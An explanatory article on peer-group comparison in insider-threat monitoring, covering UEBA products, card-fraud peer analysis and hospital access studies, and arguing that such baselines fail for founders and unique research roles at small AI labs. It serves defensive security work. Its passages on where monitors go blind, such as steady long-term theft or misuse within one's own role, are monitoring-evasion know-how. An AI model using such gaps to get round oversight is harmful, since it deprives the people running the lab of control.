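# Peer-group comparison in insider monitoring, and why it fails for founders and one-of-a-kind research roles

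## How companies look for insider misuse in activity logs

Insider threat detection is the branch of computer security that deals with people who have permission to use the system. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop an employee who logs in with a valid account and copies files for a competitor, so companies record what their staff do on company systems and search the records for signs of misuse. Software does most of the searching. One kind, sold by Microsoft, Splunk and others, works out what normal activity looks like, in part by comparing each person with colleagues in similar jobs, and sends unusual cases to a human reviewer.

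Definitions of an insider vary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, includes anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them, so a repair technician can count. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) collects nearly a dozen other definitions, including Bishop's from 2005, which describes a trusted party "given the power to violate one or more rules" of a security policy. Such violations are hard to detect because the computer permits the act and only the organization's rules forbid it. Here, an insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's systems, whether an ordinary employee, an executive or the founder. Insider misuse is the use of that access for purposes the organization has not sanctioned. This excludes accidents, which CISA's definition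 of insider threat also covers.

### What the logs record

An activity log is a running list of events. Each entry typically gives a person, an action, the thing acted on and a time. For example, one entry might show an account signing in from a particular laptop at 9:02, and the next might show it opening a particular document at 9:14. Microsoft Sentinel, the security product described in Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, reads sign-ins, changes to accounts and roles, and operations on cloud storage and databases. According to Microsoft's reference list, it also reads a record of each new program that starts on Windows machines.

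Google has used its own system, Facade, since 2018. According to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), it monitors document openings, queries to data tables, and requests to internal websites and services. It ignores what the documents contain and uses only the history of who has opened them. A year of Google's activity came to about ten trillion actions, which the engineers cut to about ten billion, partly by keeping one entry per person and resource in each two-hour window and partly by discarding resources that more than 2,000 people open in a day.

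AI labs can also look for misuse in records of what staff ask the company's own models to do. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies that must report on the risks of their internal models, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) want developers to state whether they log all such interactions and search the logs for anomalies. Practice varies. The Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), listed logging all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days as a possible safeguard. At least one company selected it, while another replied only that its safeguards depended on the product and the use case.

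Logs can also be incomplete, and no scoring method can assess events that nobody recorded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging on its human feedback platforms. The filters stayed off from May 2025 to April 2026.

### From an event to a review

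The simplest detector is a fixed rule, such as an alert for more than five failed logins in ten minutes. Rules work well against known kinds of misconduct. As Kantchelian and colleagues point out, they cannot cover every way of abusing access, and software trained on past incidents has the same weakness, because the next insider will probably have a different goal and method. User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) software instead uses the logs to build a record of normal activity, called the baseline, and flags departures from it.

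*Beyond Logs*, a tutorial from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, shows how to set an alert threshold for each user's daily failed logins. The software averages the user's daily count over the past 90 days and adds four standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how far the daily count usually strays from its average). One user in the tutorial had a threshold of 9.91 and then failed to log in 200 times, so the software raised an alert. The multiplier of four can be changed, and a larger one produces fewer alerts but misses more incidents.

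Commercial products combine many such comparisons into a score. Sentinel gives each activity an "investigation priority" from 0 to 10, with the highest scores for activities least expected of that person.

Microsoft's insider-risk product, Purview, raises an alert when someone's activity meets the conditions of a policy the company has set up. Ready-made policies include ones for data theft by departing staff and risky use of AI. A reviewer, who by default sees a pseudonym instead of the person's name, then dismisses the alert or opens a case. The case contains a timeline of the person's activity and the relevant files and messages, and may end in a reminder notice or go to the legal team. In January 2026, CISA advised that a mixed team should manage insider risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* lists security, legal, human resources and operations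 as functions to include.

Alerts need human review because they show only that something was unusual. Microsoft cautions that the anomalies it lists do not necessarily indicate "malicious or even suspicious behavior". A reviewer has to find out whether the person had a reason, which usually requires knowing their role, team and current projects.

### Three baselines

To decide whether activity is unusual, the products in common use can compare it with the person's own past, their peer group, or the whole organization. A peer group is the set of people whose activity serves as the baseline for one person, and products build it from such things as a shared manager or a shared mailing list. Sentinel makes all three comparisons. When someone opens a file, it sets one true-or-false flag for whether that file is uncommon for the user over the past 10 days, and two more for whether it is uncommon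 among the user's peers and across the organization over the past 180 days.

The differences are easiest to see with one measure at one company. The example lab is a fictional AI developer with 60 people: a founder who is also chief executive, a chief scientist, an infrastructure lead, 30 researchers, 15 engineers and 12 other staff. The measure is how many documents from outside their own project a person opens per day. Researchers average 5, with a standard deviation of 3. The chief scientist, whose job is to follow every project, averages 40.

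Suppose a researcher whose own record matches those figures opens 25 such documents one Tuesday. Splunk's formula puts the threshold at 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, so the day raises an alert. If another researcher has opened 14 a day since joining, that count is normal for them, and only a comparison with the other researchers shows that it is high. The main attraction of peer groups is that they can expose a habit that was wrong from the start. The organization-wide baseline is coarser, because it mixes researchers with accountants. It is most useful for acts that nobody in the company has performed before, such as a first login from a new country.

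Whether the chief scientist's 40 documents look unusual depends on the baseline. Forty is an ordinary day compared with the chief scientist's own past, but it is eight times the researchers' average. The comparison with the researchers will give the same result tomorrow, even though nothing improper has happened.

### False alarms, missed cases and the alert budget

If each person at the example lab generates 1,000 logged events a day, the lab logs 60,000 events a day, almost all of them legitimate. A false alarm is an alert that legitimate activity sets off, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate events that set one off. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 60 false alarms every day.

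Sixty alerts a day is a heavy load for a company of 60. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI use in security teams, puts the median organization at roughly 100 security alerts a day in total. If a reviewer needs fifteen minutes per alert, 60 alerts take fifteen hours. The alert budget is the number of alerts that the available reviewers can examine in a day. If the lab's budget is 20, 40 alerts go unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which is two-thirds in this example. Unless the scores rank real misuse near the top, it is as likely as any other alert to go unread.

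The bigger problem is that misuse is rare. If it occurs at the lab on one working day in 250 and involves ten events, and the software catches five of them, reviewers receive 5 true alerts and about 15,000 false ones over the year, or 3,000 false alarms for each real one. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) restates it and adds that the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's day were unusable because none could get its false alarm rate below one in a thousand, the rate in this example.

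Measurements from working security teams are consistent with this arithmetic. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how false alarms change detection rules, cites a security center where Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, and 49% correctly matched a rule but were triggered by activity that had a business reason. That center was watching for attacks in general, so its percentages do not carry over directly to insiders, but they show that detection software can work as designed and still flag legitimate work. Maintainers often respond to such alerts by adding an exclusion, an instruction to stop alerting on that activity. This saves reviewers' time, but the software will then also miss attacks that involve the same activity.

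The other way to save time is to demand a higher score before raising an alert, but this misses more cases. Facade provides the best available evidence of how many. Fifteen Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal area of work, including information on unreleased hardware and AI research. Each day the system ranked everyone in the company by how strange their past week had been. Reviewers who examined ten people a day would have reached three or four of the fifteen. That is a strong result in a workforce of more than 100,000, but it leaves eleven or twelve undetected. The test also favored the system, because it assumed that reviewers would recognize any attacker they examined and it sent the volunteers outside their own work, where Facade is strongest. Kantchelian and colleagues say that the system cannot detect a rogue employee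 who takes sensitive files relevant to their own job.

A small company can review a larger share of its employees. Ten reviews a day at Google cover fewer than one employee in ten thousand, while the example lab could review one person per working day and cover all 60 in twelve weeks. AI may increase review capacity further. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists insider threat detection among the defenses that have been held back by the human effort they require and that AI agents could make practical. But a human or AI reviewer examining the chief scientist's 40 documents still needs some idea of what a chief scientist ordinarily opens.

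### Why AI labs are a hard case

Insider misuse matters at an AI lab because staff can use models that the public can't. Delaney and colleagues note that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release; Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models may stay internal. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model that it had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

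Staff may also have access to models with fewer restraints. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the "helpful-only" models that companies use in research, which comply with any request, and notes that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system toward harmful goals. Delaney and colleagues list large cyberattacks, weapons development, sabotage of research and theft of the model among the possible results. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than the company had yet made. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds the concentration of power within labs, a concern that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar developed in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups.

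Fewer people hold this kind of access at the top of a company. One of the safeguards in the Future of Life Institute's survey is to give helpful-only models only to staff with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. This is a sensible control, but it leaves fewer colleagues whose records could show what legitimate use looks like. Vendors do recognize that senior people carry more risk, and Microsoft recommends "more aggressive risk scoring" for executives and for IT administrators with wide access. This helps only if the score separates their misuse from their ordinary work, and a peer score can do that only if they have suitable peers. The example lab's 30 researchers can serve as a baseline for one another, but the founder, the chief scientist and the infrastructure lead each have a job that no one else in the company does, and between them they can reach nearly everything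 the lab has.

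## Peer groups: how colleagues are matched and how a deviation is scored

Whether the chief scientist looks suspicious depends on whom the software picks as peers and how it measures the gap between them. Statisticians who study bank-card fraud have described both steps in more detail than most software vendors do. Richard Bolton and David Hand of Imperial College London described a method called peer group analysis in a 2001 conference paper. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes the general task as comparing observed data with expected values, which can come from an account's own past or from similar accounts. The comparison produces a suspicion score, and investigators start with the highest scores.

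Suppose a cardholder who usually spends £100 a week spends £300 one week in December. Compared with the cardholder's own past spending, this might mean that a thief has the card. If a hundred customers with similar habits also tripled their spending that week, Christmas shopping is the more likely cause.

Hand later worked with David Weston, Niall Adams and others, in partnership with four banks, to turn the idea into a full procedure. They were already thinking of applying it to employees too. A bank has to work out which of its customers resemble one another, but Weston, Adams and colleagues pointed out in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis* (2007) that people with the same job description already form a natural group.

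### Scoring a card against its neighbors

Card payments arrive at irregular times, so the procedure first summarizes each account's activity over a fixed period as a set of numbers, called features. Weston and colleagues used three features: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and the entropy of the merchant categories. Entropy measures how evenly the transactions are spread over 17 categories (16 kinds of merchant, plus cash machines). It is zero if every transaction falls in one category, such as supermarkets, and rises as the transactions spread out.

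To find each account's peers, Weston and colleagues split its past transactions into eight windows and calculated the three features for each window, which gave 24 numbers per account. They rescaled the numbers so that no feature counted for more because of its units. An account's peers were its nearest neighbors, the accounts whose 24 numbers were closest to its own. Because the comparison uses all eight windows, peers must have behaved similarly throughout the period. Two customers with the same average spending make poor peers if one spends steadily and the other spends everything in a single week.

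Every midnight, the software then calculates the three features again for the past seven days, both for the account and for its peers. It measures how far the account lies from the peers with a formula called the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √[(y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)]

Here y is the account's three features, written as a column, and μ is the average of the same features across the peers, so y − μ is the gap between them. C is the peers' covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies among the peers and how closely the features rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, shrinks the gap in features where the peers differ widely and enlarges it where they are similar. The raised T turns the column into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. In employee monitoring, that number is a peer score, which measures how far a person's activity is from the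 peer group's.

With only one feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. The researcher in the example lab who opened 25 outside documents in a day therefore has a peer score of (25 − 5) / 3, or about 6.7.

The formula is more useful with several features. Suppose the lab also counts how many different projects those documents come from, and that this averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. People who open more documents usually open them from more projects, so the two counts have a correlation of 0.8. One day, one researcher opens 11 documents from four projects, and another opens 11 from a single project. Neither person is more than two standard deviations from the average on either count, but the first has a peer score of 2.1 and the second a score of 4.8. The second score is higher because colleagues who open that many documents rarely open them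 all from one project. A researcher going through one other team's files may have just joined that team or may be collecting its work, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the score.

The last step is to flag for fraud any account whose distance exceeds a threshold, which the formula does not supply. Weston and colleagues evaluated their method by how much fraud a card company would find for a given number of investigations, so in practice the company sets the threshold according to how many alerts it can investigate.

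The procedure compares an account's activity with that of its peers over the same seven days, so it can allow for Christmas, when the peers' average moves along with the account. It tests an account only on days when the customer used the card, so a long period without card use never raises a flag.

### What the card experiment found

Weston and colleagues tested the procedure on four months of card data. They selected about 4,000 accounts with more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months, and used those months to find each account's neighbors. In the fourth month, 6% of the accounts, or roughly 240, had fraud. Each day of that month, the software compared every account in use with its 100 nearest neighbors that had also been active in the past week.

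A thief who empties an account in an afternoon would stand out against any group of accounts, so the experiment needed to show that similar accounts make a better baseline than accounts in general. Weston and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with all the other accounts as the peer group. They then compared the share of defrauded accounts that each version missed at each possible number of flags per day.

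The peer groups did better, but Weston and colleagues plotted the difference as curves and gave no summary figure. The chart's scale runs to one tenth in either direction, so the difference in the share of frauds missed was probably less than ten percentage points. They concluded that some accounts follow one another closely enough for the method to work, and that it can find frauds that do not look unusual against the whole population.

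They also tried dropping from each comparison the quarter of peers that had strayed furthest from their own peer groups that day. Without this step, defrauded accounts can enter the baseline and hide other frauds, a problem known as masking. In an abstract with the same title, Weston, Hand and colleagues mention a way to choose a suitable group size for each account automatically.

The experiment's conditions favored the method. Every account had enough activity to show its owner's habits in detail, and the software could choose each group of 100 from about 4,000 accounts, whereas the example lab has too few staff to fill one group.

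### How employers choose the peers

Employers can start from a staff list and group colleagues who share a role, such as a job title, function or department. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, includes this approach in its catalog of defensive techniques. The entry, *Job Function Access Pattern Analysis*, defines it as finding anomalies by comparing a person's access with behavioral profiles of people in the same role. A profile might contain the number of transactions or the volume of data per day. MITRE warns that the technique can produce false positives.

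Matching people by job title works only if someone keeps the titles up to date. Derek Lin, chief data scientist at the security company Exabeam, which sells behavior analytics, observed in *Who Do I Belong To?* (2016) that any one field in a company's user directory, such as department or title, typically covered between 50% and 90% of users. Lin also noted that companies often fail to correct the entries when people change roles or projects. Anyone without a label drops out of the comparison. A lab of 60 people could fill in its directory by hand, so this is mainly a problem for large companies.

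Microsoft Purview uses three kinds of peer group to check whether someone has sent an unusual amount of data out of the company over the past 30 days. *Create and manage insider risk management policies* lists people who use similar sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service; people close to one another in the reporting structure; and people with similar job titles who are also close in that structure. A "Senior Sales Manager" and a "Lead Sales Manager" in the same organization would count as peers. If a company has not recorded its hierarchy and titles, Purview groups people by SharePoint sites instead. By default, it scores outgoing data against the norms of the whole organization.

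Sentinel, the other Microsoft product, ranks each user's 20 closest peers by their shared membership in security groups (lists of accounts with the same permissions), mailing lists and similar groups, according to Microsoft. Smaller groups carry more weight. Microsoft takes this weighting from TF-IDF, a text-search technique that gives rare words more weight than common ones.

In the standard form of that technique, a group's weight is the logarithm of the company's size divided by the group's size. At the example lab, the all-staff mailing list would have a weight of ln(60/60), which is zero, since everyone belongs to it. A list of all 30 researchers would have a weight of about 0.7, and a four-person project list about 2.7, so sharing the project list would count about as much as sharing four lists of 30 people. This suits research work, where project teams often cut across job titles.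 But a ranking only orders the peers, and even the first-ranked peer may do quite different work. A peer group of twenty would also include a third of the lab.

Splunk says its product can form peer groups without labels, using clustering to group accounts that behave alike. It compares logins, events in the user directory, and where accounts connect from and to. It recalculates the groups daily and puts each account with directory activity in exactly one behavior group. Splunk also keeps groups based on organizational units, access privileges and human-resources records, and different detection models use different groups. For example, the model that looks for data theft uses the organizational unit.

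People rarely fit a single group. Lin describes a user who works in research and development, is based in Chicago, administers the company's GitHub repository and is also an executive. Comparing the same act with each of these four groups can give four different results, and someone in three groups gets more scrutiny than someone in one. Small groups also tend to produce more alerts than large ones. To address this, Exabeam gives each person a degree of membership in each group. It measures how far the person's past behavior is from every other member's, for example by comparing how often they use the same systems, then combines those distances, perhaps by averaging them. The closer the person is to the group, the more the comparison with that group counts.

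For example, suppose a researcher at the example lab has gradually moved into engineering and, based on the records, now has a membership of 0.2 in the research group and 0.8 in the engineering group. The researcher then uses the deployment system for the first time, which on a ten-point scale scores 9 among researchers and 1 among engineers. A weighted average, the simplest way to combine the two scores, gives 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is unlikely to raise an alert. If the directory still lists the person as a researcher, a comparison based on titles alone would give a score of 9.

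The same measurements can show whether a group's members behave alike. If their behavior has little in common, Lin suggests discarding the group. Exabeam can also derive new groups directly from behavior, which helps find teams that the directory does not list.

Grouping employees by behavior can hide a long-standing improper habit if the habit helped form the group. If an employee has browsed other teams' files since joining, software that groups people by the files they open may match that employee with managers, who browse widely for their work. The employee then looks normal, whereas grouping by job title would have placed them among people who do not browse. Weston and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing accounts that were free of fraud while the software learned their habits, but an employer usually cannot ensure that its employees are behaving properly during that period.

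### Tests on hospital and company records

Hospitals are a good place to test peer comparison because staff need wide access to records and the computer logs each use. *Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems* (Chen, Nyemba and Malin, 2012) describes the community anomaly detection system (CADS). It uses access logs to find communities of staff who tend to open the same patients' records, then looks for people who do not fit well into any of them. The researchers, at Vanderbilt University, tested it on three months of logs from a large medical center, with simulated insiders added.

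MetaCADS, a version of CADS, also takes account of what the records are about, such as a patient's diagnoses. It performed better than plain CADS when there were few insiders and worse when there were many. Insiders who open similar kinds of records can look like a community themselves.

CADS scores a person's behavior as a whole, while SNAD (specialized network anomaly detection), a related Vanderbilt system, scores each opening of a record separately. For each patient, SNAD calculates how similar the staff who opened the record are, on average, in the other records they use. It then recalculates the average without one of them. If the average similarity is much higher without that person, their access gets a high score. The staff who opened a record thus serve as one another's peer group for that record.

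The researchers ran SNAD on 30 weeks of the medical center's 2006 logs, covering 6,015 users, 130,457 patients and about 1.3 million accesses. Nobody knew which real accesses were improper, so they added false ones by picking users at random and having them open random records. They measured success with AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen intrusion scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate access, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

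SNAD reached an AUC of about 0.65 with one false access by one user and 0.9 with 30 false accesses. When the researchers varied both the number of intruders and the number of accesses, it averaged 0.83 on the hospital data and 0.91 on a second dataset, of edits to Wikipedia's discussion pages. It outperformed a more complex method that looks for broad patterns in the data. For detecting a single improper act, then, the people directly connected with the record seem to be the better comparison.

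The researchers attribute the lower hospital score to how hospital teams are formed. Teams draw on more than a hundred job titles, depending on who is available, so the people who open a patient's record often have little else in common, and removing one of them barely changes the group's average similarity. The researchers also expected SNAD to raise false alarms about people whose roles connect them to others in unusual ways, such as administrators.

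The random intrusions were probably easier to detect than real misuse would be. For example, a nurse who looks up the record of a neighbor being treated on the nurse's own ward would resemble the other staff who opened it. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* reports that researchers have rarely tested such systems on real hospital audit logs and have not thoroughly examined how to set baselines by role.

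The closest counterpart from an ordinary company is *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database*, a 2013 project that monitored the real office activity of about 5,500 users, some 5.5 million actions a day. A separate team inserted malicious activity for the detectors to find. The researchers defined more than 100 features and designed a visual language that let analysts choose the features, baseline, peer group and time period for each search. Their best result was an AUC of 0.979, far better than chance, but it reflects many methods together and does not measure how much the peer groups contributed.

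### Combining a person's peers with their past

One way to isolate the contribution of peers is to score each person against their own past and against their peer group, then vary the weight on each score. *A Fusion Model Based on Dynamic Web Browsing Behavior Analysis for IoT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) did this with records of which websites employees visited.

The first score is based on the observation that each person keeps visiting new sites at a fairly steady pace. The software fits a curve, f(t) = αtᵞ + b, to each person's running total of sites visited, where t is the day and α, γ and b are constants it estimates for that person. If the total rises above the curve, the excess is the score. Totals on or below the curve score zero, because misuse usually involves visiting new sites.

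For the second score, the software forms peer groups from people who visit the same sites. As in Sentinel, a site that only two people visit links them more strongly than one the whole company visits. The score is how much a person's average distance from their peers has grown, so someone who has always been a little unlike their peers gets no extra score for it. Weston's measure, by contrast, is the distance itself.

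Wang and colleagues put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average. If the peer score has a weight of 0.2, someone who scores 0.3 against their own past and 0.9 against their peers gets 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. In their test, combining the scores generally worked better than using either alone, and it worked best when the peer score had 10% to 30% of the weight and the score against the person's own past had the rest.

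The test may have understated the value of peer comparison. In the simulated attack, an employee starts browsing job sites and approaches a competitor for work, then copies data to a thumb drive before leaving. The first score measures this kind of sudden interest in new websites. Someone who had taken a little data every week since their first day would show no such change.

The data were also artificial. Wang and colleagues used 17 months of records for 1,000 simulated employees from the standard benchmark in this field, the dataset from CERT, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticizes the CERT data for their limited variety of behavior and for lacking the chat threads, tickets and code-change descriptions common in a modern company's records. Real colleagues may resemble one another less than simulated ones do,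 or in different ways, so the best weight at a real company could be quite different.

A more recent detector uses role as one input among many. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, tested it partly on a subset of the CERT data covering 252 users over 501 days. (SIEM software gathers security logs and looks for connections between them.) For each user and day, the detector calculates how far the person departs from others in the same role, along with measures such as after-hours activity, file copying and email to outside addresses. It does not confirm a case until several kinds of evidence agree.

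In a separate simulation with eight malicious insiders, this last requirement cut the average number of false positives per run from 33.7 to 0.2, but each case took longer to confirm. The improvement comes from requiring more evidence. It does not show what comparison by role adds, because the simulation did not vary that comparison, which was part of the CERT test. Even so, the design is sensible, because peer scores are more useful as one piece of evidence than as grounds for an alert.

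### What colleagues add to the picture

The strongest argument for peer groups is that they provide context a human reviewer would otherwise have to supply. According to Ciocarlie and colleagues, that context includes the person's role, their current task, the data involved and the wider organization. A peer group gives a rough version of the first two with almost no extra work, since people in the same role often have similar tasks at the same time.

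Suppose that in the week before a model release, the example lab's 30 researchers check one another's work, and each opens about 20 documents a day from other projects. If their own records match the usual figures, all of them exceed the threshold of 17, and a detector that uses only their past will raise 30 alerts a day, more than the lab's limit of 20. If the software instead compares the researchers with one another on the same day, the average is 20. With a standard deviation of 4, someone who opens 22 documents is unremarkable, and someone who opens 60 has a peer score of 10, so the reviewers have one person to ask about.

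Peer comparison also helps with new activity. The first time someone logs on to a server, their own history shows only that the login is new. Lin's rule raises the risk score if none of the person's peers use that server and lowers it if they typically do. A new employee, who has no history at the company, can be compared with the rest of the team from the first day.

How much of this benefit a company gets depends on the period the comparison covers. Weston's method uses what the peers did in the same week, so it adjusts at once when everyone's work changes. The Sentinel peer flag described earlier covers 180 days, so it is better at recognizing settled habits than recent changes. On the first day of a shared project, the first few people to open its files may all look unusual.

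Peer comparison can also understate a real threat. During the release week, a researcher who opened 30 documents a day to copy them for a competitor would have a peer score of only 2.5. Compared with the researcher's own past, that would be a sixfold increase, but an honest colleague who was asked to check more work could show the same increase. It therefore makes sense to keep both scores and send a reviewer the details of each, even if the peer score has the smaller weight.

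All of these benefits depend on several people doing similar work at about the same time. Even with thousands of accounts to choose from, Weston and colleagues cautioned that peer group analysis may not work for every account. They devised a measure of how closely an account's peers follow it, so that a bank could tell in advance where the method was likely to fail.

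## What it means to have no peers

A peerless user is someone whose legitimate activity cannot be predicted from any available peer group. If a bank cannot find similar accounts to compare with one card account, it can monitor that account another way and lose little, but at a small AI lab, the peerless users may be the people with the most access.

The word "legitimate" matters because a thief's activity is also hard to predict from colleagues' records. A researcher who steals files still has good peers, and the theft stands out against their ordinary work. "Available" limits the search to people whose logs the company can read. The best peer for the example lab's chief scientist is probably a rival's chief scientist, whose logs the lab will never see. A group "predicts" someone's activity if that person's ordinary days fall within the range of its members' activity.

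A person can have peers on one measure and none on another. A founder who reads files that nobody else opens may still sign in from the same office and at the same hours as everyone else.

### Titles and group sizes can mislead

Someone with a unique job title can still have peers. The example lab's only recruiter may spend the day in email, calendars and shared documents much as the office manager does, which would make each a fair comparison for the other. People in very small groups can also have close peers. Two engineers who take turns on call may have almost identical records over a month, although scores calculated from a group of two are unreliable.

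A shared title can cause the opposite problem by giving someone apparent peers who do different work. According to Anthropic's July 2025 careers page, *Join the team*, the company's research and engineering hires "all share a single title", Member of Technical Staff. If the example lab did the same, the title would cover 47 of its 60 people: the researchers, the engineers, the chief scientist and the infrastructure lead. Software that groups people by title would then find 46 peers for the infrastructure lead, whose work would be as unusual as before. Purview also checks that people with similar titles are close in the reporting structure, but a lab with only two or three layers of management has little structure to check.

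By November 30, 2026, Anthropic had dropped the sentence about the single title. The later version of the page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still describes engineers doing "lots of research" and researchers doing lots of engineering, so even separate titles would reveal little about a person's day. The job advertisements in Anthropic's *Join our team* have much narrower titles, such as "TPU Kernel Engineer" (a TPU is Google's specialized AI chip) and "Software Engineer, Sandboxing". At a lab of 60, most titles that narrow would have one holder. The same engineer could therefore have dozens of peers or none, depending on which title the directory used.

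### Measuring how closely a group follows a person

A better approach is to compare the records themselves. For each period, Weston and colleagues take the gap between an account and each of its peers, square it, and average the squares. With one feature, the formula is:

q = (1/k) × Σ (y − xᵢ)²

Here y is the person's value, xᵢ is the value for peer i, and the sum runs over all k peers. With several features, their squared gaps are added together. Q, the quality of the peer group, is the average of q over the test period, and a smaller Q means the peers follow the person more closely. Weston and colleagues first rescale the features for the whole population in each period, so that a gap in a busy month counts the same as one in a quiet month.

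Researchers at the example lab open an average of 5 outside documents a day, with a standard deviation of 3. If their counts vary independently, the average squared gap between two researchers is 3² + 3² = 18, so a typical researcher has a Q of about 18. If the chief scientist opens 40 every day, the chief scientist's Q is (40 − 5)² + 3² = 1,234, nearly 70 times as large. Rescaling would divide both numbers by the same amount and leave the ratio unchanged.

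Weston and colleagues did not set a cutoff for Q, but one follows from the alert threshold. With a single measure, Q is the average squared gap between the person and the group's average, plus the group's variance (the standard deviation squared, here 9). Subtracting the variance from Q, dividing by the variance and taking the square root gives the person's typical peer score. This is √((18 − 9) / 9) = 1 for a researcher and √((1,234 − 9) / 9) = 11.7 for the chief scientist. If the lab raises alerts at four standard deviations, the cutoff is 4² × 9 + 9 = 153. Anyone with a higher Q will set off an alert on a typical day without having done anything wrong.

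Lin's test of a group's cohesion, which discards groups whose members behave too differently, also needs a threshold, but Lin doesn't give a number for it. One very different member can make the test go wrong. Among the 30 researchers, the average squared gap over all pairs is 18, and adding the chief scientist raises it to about 96. If the threshold is lenient enough to keep the group, the chief scientist gets a useless baseline, but if it is strict enough to discard the group, the 30 researchers lose a good one. It is safer to test each person against the group.

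Exabeam's degree of membership does this, but for a peerless user the result depends on how the software applies the membership weight, which Lin leaves open. Suppose the chief scientist has a weight of 0.05 in the research group, the only group on record, and an ordinary day scores 9 out of 10 for strangeness. If the software multiplies the two, the score falls to 0.45 and no alert ever reaches a reviewer. If it first rescales the person's weights to add up to one, the score stays at 9 and an alert arrives every day. Multiplying spares everyone the daily alerts but is probably worse for security, because it turns off peer comparison for someone who can open almost anything.

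A person can also be far from their peers and still be predictable from them. In the week before a release, when the researchers' average rises from 5 documents to 20, the chief scientist's count might rise from 40 to 55. Q would still be very poor, but the gap has stayed at 35, so anyone who knew its usual size could have predicted the chief scientist's count exactly. A fairer test would measure how much the gap varies from its usual size. Wang and colleagues' web-browsing detector works on a similar principle, since it counts only growth in a person's distance from their peers.

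A high Q can also come from a long-standing improper habit, so someone has to confirm that the odd activity belongs to the work.

### Four people at the example lab

By these tests, the chief scientist has no peers in the number of documents opened, but may be predictable if the gap from other employees is steady.

The infrastructure lead is harder to compare with colleagues, because much of the job consists of actions that researchers never take, such as changing who can read a storage system, restoring a backup or copying a whole directory to a new machine. The researchers' daily count for each of these is zero, so their records can't be used to estimate how many backups an infrastructure lead should restore in a month. The engineers may provide a partial comparison if some of them share the on-call work.

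Data from other companies would not help much either. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) describes how Discovery Loop, an AI lab that Jeff Dean and three others founded in August 2026, took days to build the first versions of its own version control system (which tracks changes to code), distributed file system and cluster scheduler (which assigns computing jobs to machines). The people who maintain these systems leave log entries that no other company has, so a security vendor with thousands of customers would still have nothing to compare those entries with.

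A founder's work is less regular. In its first three months, Discovery Loop interviewed more than 400 people in person and raised $1.2 billion from several funds and over 200 individual investors. Raising money usually means sending confidential documents to many outside addresses. In the logs, these transfers look much like the outgoing data that insider-risk software counts, and they stop when the round closes. The activity of any group at the company would not predict their amount or timing.

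Co-founders might not be suitable peers for one another. Discovery Loop has four, and one of them, Dean, is also the chief executive. Sharing the title "co-founder" is no better evidence of similar work than sharing the title "Member of Technical Staff".

The last person is one of the 30 researchers, whose project is to find out whether the lab's models would help someone write malicious software. This researcher has the same title as 29 others and opens 5 outside documents a day, which gives an excellent Q of 18. But every day the researcher makes requests that any colleague would struggle to explain, using a version of the model that does not refuse them. A lab that scores only document counts will treat this person as having 29 peers. Once it starts scoring model queries, this person will top the list every morning.

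### Software that ranks peers always finds some

Sentinel ranks a user's colleagues by similarity and treats the top 20 as peers. Microsoft describes no minimum similarity for inclusion, so Sentinel lists peers even for a person who has none.

Suppose the example lab's founder is on a five-person leadership list and a 40-person list for the weekly research meeting, as well as the all-staff list, which has no weight. The leadership list has a weight of ln(60/5), or about 2.5, and the research list ln(60/40), or about 0.4. If the software adds up the weights of shared lists, the other four leaders take the top four places. They might be the chief scientist, the infrastructure lead, the head of finance and the head of operations, who have little in common with the founder or one another. If only the first two are also on the research list, its remaining 37 members tie for the other 16 places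 just because they attend the same meeting.

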